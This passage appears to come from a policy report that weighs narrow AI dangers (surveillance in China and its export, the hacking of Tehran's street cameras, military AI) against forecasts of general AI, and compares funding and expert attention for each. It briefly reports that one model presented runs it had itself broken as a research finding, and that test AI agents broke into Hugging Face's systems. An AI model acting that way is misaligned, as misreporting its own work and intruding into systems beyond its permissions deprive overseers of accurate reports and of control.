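The subjects of the protests fit this explanation. Homeowners, many of them affected by China's property crisis, held 305 of the 846 protests that Freedom House recorded. In the four months before the 2026 holiday, wage protests were 60% more common than a year earlier, as a slowing economy left more firms unable to pay their workers. Surveillance can frighten unpaid workers, but it does not resolve their grievance. Most of these protesters want money or a finished flat and do not threaten the government. The exception came in 2022, when months of local anger over Covid lockdowns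 grew into the "white paper" protests, in which crowds in several cities criticised the national leadership despite heavy censorship.

Carrozza and colleagues add that surveillance may create discontent as well as suppress it. People who know the state is watching them and deleting their posts may trust it less, and people with less trust are more likely to protest. This is plausible, but they do not measure how much trust China's government has lost this way.

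Censorship also complicates the evidence that surveillance works. Freedom House found that two-thirds of 2,970 Douyin posts about protests had disappeared from the app, the Chinese version of TikTok. Posts about protests in Beijing or Xinjiang and about police violence were among the most likely to be deleted. If officials hide more protests in the places with the most surveillance, the technology will appear to prevent protests that merely went unreported. Beraja and colleagues, whose data end in 2020, reply that they found similar effects for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently.

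Repression may even make the software worse. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang argues that people who fear the state hide their opinions, which leaves less useful information for training its AI. According to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), he tested this on 10 million posts from the social network Weibo, using a program that a Chinese company had used to score posts for political sensitivity. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reprints his finding that such programs become less accurate as censorship and repression increase.

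Yang's result concerns programs that judge what people write. It applies much less to face matching, because people can hide their opinions more easily than their faces. A state could therefore become very good at following known opponents while getting worse at noticing new ones.

East Germany watched its people closely and still misjudged them. In 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff and many more informants in a country of 16 million, yet the government lost control within weeks that autumn. The economist Timur Kuran later argued that because people had hidden their views, neither the government nor its opponents knew how little support the government had until the crowds appeared. But this one case doesn't show that close surveillance generally fails to keep governments in power, since North Korea watches its people at least as closely and the same family has ruled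 it since the 1940s.

Dictators are also more often removed by insiders than by protest. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two-thirds of them, and popular uprisings about a tenth. The studies of face recognition in China cover protests but not coups. Surveillance could help a ruler watch his generals, but it also gives great power to whoever runs the system, who could join a plot.

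### Selling surveillance abroad

China's surveillance industry grew partly out of unrest at home. *AI-tocracy* found that companies produced about 49% more software within two years of winning a security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, and became more likely to export. The same team's *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, in which 36 countries sold surveillance AI to 136. China made 250 of the sales and the United States 215.

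Unlike American sales, China's sales of surveillance systems go disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies. These governments were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest. Purchases from the United States did not follow this pattern, nor did purchases by established democracies. This suggests that some rulers buy Chinese systems to deal with protesters. The data come largely from company announcements, so secret deals are missing.

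Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest also saw their elections become less fair. They do not say that the purchases caused this. A ruler determined to hold on to power may buy cameras, import weapons and harass the opposition all at once. Beraja and colleagues also found a noisier decline in election fairness among countries that bought American systems.

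The countries that bought more were less likely to become democracies later. One of the 21 did, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. With so few countries, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in nine.

Carrozza and colleagues think these sales matter most in countries that are only partly authoritarian. China spent decades building its network of neighbourhood committees and local police before it added AI, and a government without such a network can now buy much of the technology ready-made. They add that a system connected to the national identity database is hard to remove, even after the rulers who bought it have gone. If Zhang is right, however, a government that buys the cameras without already having enough loyal officials to act on what they record will get much less than China has.

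The export evidence so far suggests that rulers who buy automated surveillance become harder to remove. It does not show that the technology has caused unrest or war in the countries that bought it.

### When an enemy watches through the cameras

In Iran, by contrast, a government's surveillance helped a foreign enemy. On 28 February 2026, at the start of the war, an air strike in Tehran killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Kang and Mednick (2026), in *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent*, reported for the Associated Press that Israel had tracked him partly through the city's street cameras. Iran had installed tens of thousands of these cameras in response to waves of protest, but they did not prevent the latest wave, in January, when the authorities killed many thousands of people.

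Kang and Mednick cited two anonymous sources, an intelligence official who knew about the operation and a person who had been briefed on it. The second source said that Israel had hacked almost all of Tehran's traffic cameras years earlier and was sending the footage to its own servers. At least one camera showed where people parked near the leadership compound. Algorithms then helped work out where these people lived, how they travelled to work and whom they guarded.

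AI made this practical. Analysts might once have needed weeks or months to search so much video for one person. Software can now do it almost instantly from a simple keyword.

The *Financial Times* had already published a similar account. *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination*, Berman's summary of that account, adds that the CIA had a human source. According to Lawfare, Israel had also penetrated mobile phone networks, and used the networks and the cameras to confirm that Khamenei's meeting that morning was going ahead.

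Both accounts rely on unnamed people, possibly the same ones, and Israeli intelligence benefits from seeming to see everything. But there is good independent evidence that outsiders had access to the cameras. In 2022 a group that said it had hacked more than 5,000 of them published gigabytes of footage. In September 2025 a senior Iranian politician, Mahmoud Nabavian, complained that "all the cameras at our intersections" were in Israel's hands. It is less clear how much the cameras contributed. Amit Assa, a former officer of Israel's security service Shin Bet, said that such operations draw on many sources and that cameras mainly help confirm a person's identity.

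Democracies have this problem too. Israeli media reported that Hamas hacked cameras in southern Israel to watch army patrols before its attack in October 2023. Russian hackers have broken into cameras in Kyiv and at border crossings. Since the war began, Iranian hackers have stepped up attacks on cameras in Israel, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Many of these cameras are privately owned. The Jerusalem Post's *Hackers use cameras to track troops, military targets in Israel, Ukraine* describes a poultry farmer in northern Israel who found that the camera over his chicken coop had switched to Arabic. The security engineer Paul Marrapese found nearly three million unprotected feeds in a worldwide scan this year. A government that connects its cameras to control its population gives an intruder a better view than scattered private cameras would.

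The Tehran case bears more directly on war between states than anything else in the surveillance debate. The attackers had planned the operation for months and probably would have attacked without the cameras. But the cameras seem to have affected the timing, since the attackers moved the strike forward when they learned that Khamenei and his top officials would be together that morning.

Automated surveillance that can locate leaders could make future crises more dangerous. A state that knows where its rival's leaders are has a reason to strike before they move. Leaders who suspect they have been located have a reason to use their weapons while they can still give orders, much like the owner of missiles on open ground in Jervis's argument. A nuclear state might respond by passing launch authority to officers in the field, as the Soviet Union seems to have planned. Its leaders could also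 go into hiding, which would make them harder to reach by telephone when both sides most need to talk.

Governments can also take less drastic precautions. NEWSru.co.il's *FT* (2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report that, after Khamenei's death, Russia's security services switched off a camera system that protected the country's leadership.

### Why a quiet state can still be a danger

The studies from China suggest that face recognition has, at least for now, strengthened the state's internal order rather than destabilised it. That order does not help the people the technology is used against. Xinjiang has had neither a war nor a collapse, so a definition of security limited to those would leave out what the state has done to the Uyghurs.

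A secure ruler might be a better neighbour in one respect. A government that trusts its surveillance to contain unrest has little reason to interfere when a neighbour has a revolution, unlike Metternich's Austria, which feared that revolution would spread.

But fear of the public can also restrain a government that is considering war. In 2022 police in Moscow used face recognition in the metro to detain people who had protested against the invasion of Ukraine, some of them before they could reach another demonstration. Larger protests might not have changed Russia's policy, but the technology helped the government prevent them. The concern about autonomous weapons rests on a similar idea, that leaders are more willing to fight when they lose less support at home by doing so.

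The political scientist Jessica Weeks found that dictators start more military disputes when no party or other officials can remove them. If surveillance lets a ruler watch his ministers and generals as closely as he watches the public, they may no longer be able to remove him. Nobody has yet tested whether countries that buy surveillance AI become more aggressive.

Hendrycks and colleagues fear that superintelligence could make rule by surveillance permanent. Today's tools still depend on police officers and local officials to act on their alerts, and in a crisis some may refuse.

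## How far off general AI is, and how that changes the comparison

Nobody has yet built the kind of general AI that Hendrycks and colleagues fear, and people who put narrow AI first often assume that nobody will for a long time. If they are right, governments can deal with drones, forgeries and cameras now and general AI later, but if general AI is only two or three years away, governments have to prepare for both at once.

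### What forecasters mean by general AI

In the 2025 volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps estimated that general AI was 15 to 30 years away, or between 2040 and 2055. She defines it as a system that can reason, learn and plan by itself across several fields, especially when much is uncertain and the stakes are high. She assumes these dates and does not explain how she chose them. She expects precursors, such as agents that work with text, images and sound, to come sooner.

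Miles Brundage, in the same volume, thought that the AI he forecast for the end of 2027 would meet almost any reasonable definition of general AI, leaving aside physical work, because he took no position on robots. He also thought people might keep some jobs long after that because customers would still want a human involved.

The most systematic forecast, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, draws on a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions). In 2026, the median expert expected general AI by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. General AI here means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

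| Forecast | What has to exist | When |
|---|---|---|
| Kreps, 2025 | AI that reasons, learns and plans by itself across several fields | 2040 to 2055 |
| Brundage, 2025 | AI that does almost all valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people | By the end of 2027 |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI on sale that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it comes this century |
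| Superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047, if it comes this century |

The figures in the last column leave out the chance that general AI does not arrive before 2100. The institute first asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that general AI existed. It then asked for the year, assuming that this happened. An expert might give general AI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, an even chance of arriving by 2050. Overall, that expert gives general AI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050.

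But the panel's definition also makes its forecast date later. It excludes a system that surpasses people at AI research, hacking and weapons design but is mediocre at bookkeeping, and any system that a laboratory keeps secret. Either could start the rapid improvement that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, so governments cannot assume that danger will begin only in 2050. Kreps's definition is less demanding than the panel's, yet her dates are about the same, which makes them harder to defend.

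Experts of this kind have underestimated AI before. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. AI reached that level in July 2025. This miss alone proves little, since an event with an 8.6% chance happens about one time in 12. But the panel also answered in April and May 2026, before the autumn's strongest models came out. The business school professor Ethan Mollick has spoken of "almost" or "jagged" AGI in response to one of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

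### How fast AI is improving

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is how long people take on the tasks that it completes half the time. A model with a four-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person four hours, though it may need only minutes to do them.

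In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They also found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on coding. Brundage had expected AI to be superhuman in almost all aspects of coding and mathematics by the end of 2025, so he seems to have been about a year early.

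A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 74 times 27 hours, or a little over six doublings. Models would reach year-long tasks in the autumn of 2028 at the current pace, or in mid-2030 at the older pace of one doubling every seven months. Both dates are long before the panel's median, but a model that completes half of all year-long software tasks would still not be general AI.

The horizons are rough estimates. In METR's January version, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, and METR estimated the time for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. An error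 that large is a little more than one doubling, so at the current pace it would shift the dates above by four or five months.

Equal increases on the chart also do not represent equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Beyond 30 minutes, the relationship between task length and difficulty was close to regular, so this problem affects recent models less than older ones.

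The Remote Labor Index tests AI on paid freelance work, such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes 240 projects from 358 freelancers. Scale AI, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, says the median project takes a professional about 11.5 hours. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the score is the share of projects in which human judges find the AI's work at least as good as a professional's. The best system scored 2.5% in October 2025 and 16.1% in July 2026. In November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

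The research group Epoch AI has tried to automate its own work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks that its staff do, from designing graphics to drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye graded the results on the criteria they would apply to an employee (2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In November Hong reported, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that the newest models still fell short of the standard for an employee on every task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

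### Why the measures disagree

METR's 27-hour figure suggests that AI can stand in for a professional for several days, while Epoch's results suggest that a manager would send its work back every time. Part of the explanation for this discrepancy is Toner's point that developers can train models most intensively on work that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress on harder-to-check tasks might not have sped up as much.

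METR's own tests support the same conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. In Epoch's October test, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its experimental runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as an important discovery about the models it was studying.

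The tests also differ in how they score unfinished work. Epoch gives credit for each criterion a model meets, while a freelance project counts only if the whole result is good enough. If a project has ten parts and a model gets each part right 70% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete about 3% of projects. At 92% on each part, it will complete 43%. Steady improvement can therefore look like almost no progress for years and then a sudden leap, which may be what happened with the Remote Labor Index. Epoch has already seen a small version of this. It dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that job.

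The horizon also depends on the reliability required. METR found in 2025 that the horizon for 80% success was about a fifth as long as the horizon for 50%. If that ratio still holds, a 27-hour horizon at 50% becomes about five and a half hours at 80%. Records of real work suggest a much lower figure. OpenAI reported in November that its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks from its staff that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared OpenAI's records with extrapolations from METR's chart. The extrapolations implied that the best model of early September could complete 27-hour tasks 80% of the time, but Naam's estimate from OpenAI's records was about 12 minutes.

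Naam discusses several objections to this comparison. Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI, and some tasks that researchers give to agents may be impossible for anyone. The extrapolation also used time horizons converted from general benchmark scores, not ones METR measured. The gap is so large that these objections probably do not explain all of it. It shows that a 27-hour horizon is not equivalent to a 27-hour working shift, though it does not show that progress has been slow.

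General AI may develop some abilities that could threaten a rival, such as hacking, before it becomes good at strategy and diplomacy. A machine that advises a president on whether a rival is bluffing may improve slowly, because nobody can replay a crisis many times to see which advice was best. Success at hacking is easier to check, since an intruder either gets into the network or does not.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

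General AI is most likely to arrive soon if AI does much of the work of improving AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at this. Cotra (2026) summarises its main findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*: Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and AI's contribution is probably the main reason the faster pace has lasted. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.

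Cotra argues that doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling researchers' speed. Models improve because companies use more computing power and researchers find better methods. Suppose computing power had supplied 40% of the progress and better methods 60%. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve 2.7 times as fast to double the total. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, where labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the increase in the speed of discovery, so improving methods 2.7 times as fast takes about seven times as much labour.

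Cotra's own estimate is a gain of four to nine times. She raises it to about ten because researchers use up the easier discoveries sooner when they work faster. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about 12 times. Cotra says that if better AI keeps making researchers faster, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that releasing it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The reported doubling also comes from a version of Epoch's benchmark index, and benchmarks tend to favour tasks that are easy to score. In early 2026 the essay *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would soon slow as companies used up the quick gains from reinforcement learning, the reward-based training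 behind many recent improvements. It still suggested a median estimate of three years to general AI. So far METR's figures do not show the slowdown. They show a doubling every 3.6 months, which is the same tenfold yearly growth that the essay described.

Brundage's date of 2027 for general AI is possible, but it would require rapid progress on work that is hard to check. A government would nonetheless be reckless to plan as if general AI could not arrive before 2040. The evidence fits a wide range of dates within the next ten years, with a real chance of a longer wait, better than it fits either forecast. The case for putting narrow AI first therefore cannot depend on general AI being far off.

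### A worked comparison

A made-up example can show how much the arrival date of general AI matters. Suppose narrow AI brings a 1% chance each year of a serious crisis between states. The chance of avoiding one for ten years is 0.99^10, or 90.4%, so the chance of at least one crisis is 9.6%. Suppose also that general AI has a 50% chance of arriving in those ten years and, if it arrives, a 5% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of that disaster is half of 5%, or 2.5%.

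On these numbers, the narrow AI crisis is nearly four times as likely as the general AI disaster, so general AI deserves priority only if its disaster would be nearly four times as bad. If general AI were certain to arrive, its disaster would need to be only about twice as bad.

| Chance that general AI arrives within ten years | Chance of a disaster from it | How many times as bad it must be to come first |
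|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 1.9 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 3.8 |
| 20% | 1% | 9.6 |
| 5% | 0.25% | 38 |

Brundage's forecast belongs in the top row and Kreps's near the bottom. An expert who expects general AI around 2050 might choose the 20% row. The threshold changes by a factor of 20 between the top and bottom rows, but estimates of how bad each event would be differ by much more.

Suppose the narrow AI crisis would kill a million people and the general AI disaster a billion. General AI then takes priority unless its chance of arriving within ten years is below about 0.2%, and hardly anyone who has studied the question puts the chance that low. But if the narrow crisis is a nuclear war that would kill as many people as the general AI disaster, narrow AI takes priority even if general AI is certain to arrive.

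That second result depends on a strong assumption, because most crises do not become nuclear wars. If only one in 100 did, the chance of a nuclear war caused by narrow AI would be about 0.1% over the ten years. A general AI disaster of the same size would be about 26 times as likely, assuming the 50% chance that general AI arrives. People who put narrow AI first therefore need to show either that small clashes often grow into huge wars or that the 5% figure is much too high; showing that general AI is 20 years away would help them less.

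The comparison also depends on the length of the period, because a risk that recurs every year adds up. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one narrow AI crisis rises to 26%. If general AI were certain to arrive in that time and still carried a single 5% risk, its disaster would have to be about five times as bad to be the greater threat. But general AI might also be dangerous every year after it arrives, in which case its risk would grow over time too.

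### What the sum leaves out

Extra money can sometimes prevent more harm when it is spent on the smaller risk. Suppose a government has a fixed budget that could cut the chance of a narrow AI crisis from 9.6% to 8.6%, or the chance of a general AI disaster from 2.5% to 2.3%, and that the disaster would be four times as bad. If the crisis counts as 100 points of harm and the disaster as 400, the expected harm is 9.6 points from narrow AI and 10 from general AI, so general AI is the slightly larger danger. But spending the budget on narrow AI would prevent 1 point of expected harm, compared with 0.8 for general AI.

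Nobody knows the real figures. Governments can inspect today's drones and target databases and learn from their failures, which should make work on narrow AI more predictable. General AI does not exist in a settled form, so researchers may spend years studying the wrong kind of machine. But a rule for general AI might have to reach fewer people, because only a few companies can build the most advanced models, while dozens of states and armed groups can buy drones. The specialists surveyed by Saeri and colleagues expected precautions to help about equally against both kinds of danger.

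Work on general AI also has to start well before the technology arrives, because the Aspen Strategy Group expects the necessary laws and institutions to take years to negotiate. The longer a precaution takes to put in place, the smaller the chance of early arrival needed to justify starting on it now. Work on narrow AI can bring benefits sooner, because armies are already using weapons that rely on it.

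Irreversibility is harder to include in the sum, since adding up deaths treats a recoverable disaster like an irrecoverable one. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals and had decades to improve their arrangements. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a loss of control would leave no second chance. The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that uncertainty about whether general AI is possible does not excuse policymakers from taking precautions before it is too late.

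One way to account for permanence is to count a permanent disaster as many times worse than its immediate death toll, because it also takes away everything people could have done afterwards. Choosing how many times worse is a moral judgement that forecasts can't settle. If the weight is too large, any imaginable catastrophe would outweigh every present danger, however unlikely the catastrophe is, so the estimate of its probability still has to rest on evidence. The same weight applies to a nuclear war that narrow AI helped to start, if civilisation could not recover from it.

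## Whether narrow risks get too little attention

A government can ask whether existing dangers are neglected, however much weight it gives to a permanent disaster. Neglect depends on the likely harm, so one danger can get more money than another and still get too little. For example, if narrow AI accounts for three-quarters of the expected harm and gets 60% of the spending, it gets more money than general AI but still too little for its share of the harm.

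Nobody can prove that narrow risks get too little attention, because experts disagree so widely about the harm. But researchers can check parts of the claim by measuring what the public worries about, adding up what donors and governments spend, and looking at what expert panels examine. Any neglect they find may not be caused by talk of an AI catastrophe, since there could be other causes, such as military secrecy.

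### Public concern

The best evidence about the public comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

Some participants read five news headlines, each with its opening lines, about AI threatening humanity's existence. Others read about harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality. In the first experiment, participants rated what AI was capable of causing. In the second, they rated how likely each outcome was and how much it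 would matter, and in the third, they rated all three.

The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe. On a scale of 1 to 5, readers rated AI's capability to cause one 0.28 points higher in the first experiment and 0.25 points higher in the third. Their worry about present harms did not fall consistently. It rose slightly in the first experiment, but in the second, readers rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a scale of 1 to 10, as the distraction theory predicts.

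That drop just missed being statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing 69 hypotheses. Without a correction, about three of the 69 would pass an ordinary 5% test by chance even if none of the effects were real. There was no drop in the third and largest experiment, where people in every group thought AI more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

The participants gave their ratings after reading one set of headlines, so the study provides little evidence about the effects of years of coverage. It also took place before this year's jump in AI hacking. A bigger limitation is that participants could rate both dangers highly, whereas a minister with one free hour for AI before a summit, or a foundation with a fixed sum to give away, has to choose between them.

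According to the University of Zurich, Hoes concluded that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, and the data support no more than that. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes too far when it treats the study as proof that the claim of distraction from present risks is untrue. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, is more careful. It accepts that the study counts against distraction in individuals, but says the study leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. The review also cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

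The public therefore does worry about narrow harms, but mostly about those that could affect people's own lives. Hoes and Gilardi's participants were most concerned about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that campaigns about extinction had not mobilised people for long, and that concern rises when messages are about work, relationships and mental health. None of these is a danger to international security. Armed drones in a distant strait may seem as remote to most voters as a superintelligent machine, so the public could easily neglect both.

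### Research money

Private donors pay for much of the work on catastrophic AI risk. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, lists the main ones and warns that many of its figures are best guesses. Four of them show the scale:

| Donor | Giving to AI safety in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | about $177 million from January to June |
| Macroscopic | up to $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20 million to $40 million |
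| Lightcone Commons | about $20 million in its first round |

These total between $317 million and $337 million. That leaves out Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), by far the biggest donor, which is more than doubling its giving in this area. It also leaves out the OpenAI Foundation, which has announced $130 million in grants but also supports causes such as medical research. Some money may be counted twice because these donors fund one another, and some goes to other causes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave away $34.33 million in 2025, about $29 million of it to AI.

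Spending to limit narrow risks is harder to add up because it comes from many sources under many names. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, reportedly spent $68 million by late 2018 on tools for detecting manipulated images and video. The US State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, had a budget of about $61 million a year, but most of that propaganda did not involve AI. Data-protection regulators also limit surveillance. In 2024 the Dutch regulator fined the face-recognition company Clearview AI €30.5 million, and the cost of that investigation would not appear in any list of AI safety grants.

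The categories also overlap. The OpenAI Foundation's AI work covers cybersecurity and biosecurity, and Macroscopic funds efforts to prevent the misuse of AI. A grant to stop criminals from hacking with a language model counts as AI safety in the bulletin, but in Transformer's essay it would count as work on a danger that arrives well before general AI. A fair comparison would sort projects by the harm they aim to prevent, not by the donor's label.

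Funding trends are easier to compare than totals. Donors to AI safety are giving much more in 2026 than in 2025, while the US government has cut several programmes on narrow risks. The Global Engagement Center closed in December 2024 after Congress declined to renew it. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's university research, began cancelling grants for the study of misinformation. These cuts are good evidence that narrow risks have lost support in the United States, but not that concern about superintelligence was the cause, because the programmes' Republican critics objected to them as censorship.

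### Buying a weapon is not the same as making it safe

Armed forces spend far more on narrow systems than donors spend on AI safety. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget, about 40 times what the four donors in the table planned to give. In 2025 it raised the limit on Palantir's contract for the Maven Smart System to nearly $1.3 billion.

These figures mostly reflect how much the Pentagon wants the tools, so they are weak evidence that the risks of narrow AI get plenty of attention. A drone budget pays for engines, cameras and missiles, but that doesn't mean anyone is studying how two fleets of drones might start a war by accident. The request also included remotely operated aircraft, some of which need little AI.

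But some military spending limits the danger. Testing whether software mistakes a school for a barracks is safety work, even if the army pays for it as part of a weapons programme. If 2.5% of the $13.4 billion went on such testing, it would match the roughly $335 million that the four donors planned to give. The total does not show whether the share is 0.1% or 10%, and the comparison between narrow and general AI depends on that share.

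Public information about the Pentagon's testing is not encouraging. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cut the staff of the office that independently tests major weapons by about half. Earlier that year, newspapers reported plans to close the office that works to reduce civilian harm. Neither office dealt only with AI, but Pentagon investigators later listed staff cuts among the causes of the strike on the Minab school, according to Bloomberg.

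The same distinction applies to general AI. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. The four donors' $335 million is about a tenth of one per cent of $300 billion. The companies also pay for their own safety teams, so the real share is higher. Even so, people spend far more on building both narrow and general AI than on limiting their dangers, and the available figures are not enough to tell which danger gets the smaller share.

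### What the expert panels examine

The case that narrow risks are neglected is stronger when it comes to expert scrutiny. More than 100 experts contributed to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The report covers only general-purpose AI, and within that only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise from the most capable systems. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio and colleagues say they chose the new focus because policymakers most need help where scientific understanding is thinnest.

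The report examines eight risks: criminal uses of AI-made content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, effects on jobs, and effects on people's ability to think and choose for themselves. None of the eight chapters is about autonomous weapons, military targeting or state surveillance.

The International AI Safety Report does cover some narrow dangers, but mostly in civilian form. According to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*, the material on deepfakes deals with fraud, blackmail, sexual images and the reliability of evidence in court. The report also covers automation bias, which seems to have contributed to the Minab strike, but as one of AI's effects on people's ability to think for themselves. Security Management's example of such effects is a loss of medical skill: three months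 after doctors started using AI, their ability to spot tumours without it had fallen by 6%. The report does give some attention to conflict, as Bengio and colleagues find that criminals and attackers linked to states already use AI for hacking.

A group of experts can reasonably leave out a subject that others are covering. Bengio and colleagues say that their report should complement the work of a new UN body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members took up their posts in February 2026. But the UN panel cannot fill the gap on military AI, because the General Assembly resolution that created it limits its work to "the non-military domain". Its first report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) gives this as the reason it does not address military AI or lethal autonomous weapons. That report also deals mainly with general-purpose AI, although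 it examines how AI-made content erodes public trust. A narrow military program like Lavender therefore falls outside the scope of both reports.

The panel's first detailed brief, in September, was about loss of control. It examined how AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but found that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could keep control of more capable agents. The incident made loss of control a reasonable subject, but the Minab strike also happened, and the panel's mandate prevents it from examining that strike.

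Governments set this boundary by consensus. States have long resisted outside scrutiny of their weapons, which is a more likely explanation than fear of superintelligence. Even if governments allowed the work, experts might struggle to do it because much of the evidence is secret.

Other specialists study military AI. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the UN's disarmament research institute, both cited above on escalation and AI risk, publish on it regularly. In 2025, a commission set up by the Dutch government issued guidance on the responsible use of military AI. Rendall and colleagues complain that scholars of international relations have focused overwhelmingly on narrow AI. But no international scientific panel with the standing of these two panels regularly assesses military AI for governments.

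### When politicians lost interest in catastrophe

If talk of catastrophe crowds out narrow dangers, those dangers should gain attention when the talk declines. A rough test of this came in 2025. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) notes that international AI conferences focused on safety in 2023 and 2024, but that policymakers moved away from existential risk at the Paris summit in February 2025. The article supports this shift on the grounds that other harms are more urgent and resources are limited.

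The change is evidence against the idea that superintelligence always dominates the agenda. But much of the freed attention went to economic growth. At the summit, the US vice-president, J. D. Vance, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and France announced about €109 billion of investment in AI. Governments eager to build AI had reasons to play down the dangers of both narrow and general AI.

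The Brookings article's main reason for putting catastrophe aside has also become less convincing. It argued in July 2025 that AI agents were nowhere near able to do AI research at the level of an ordinary technician. METR's later finding that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic suggests otherwise. This removes much of the article's case for leaving general AI until later, though narrow harms remain just as urgent.

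### The distraction argument

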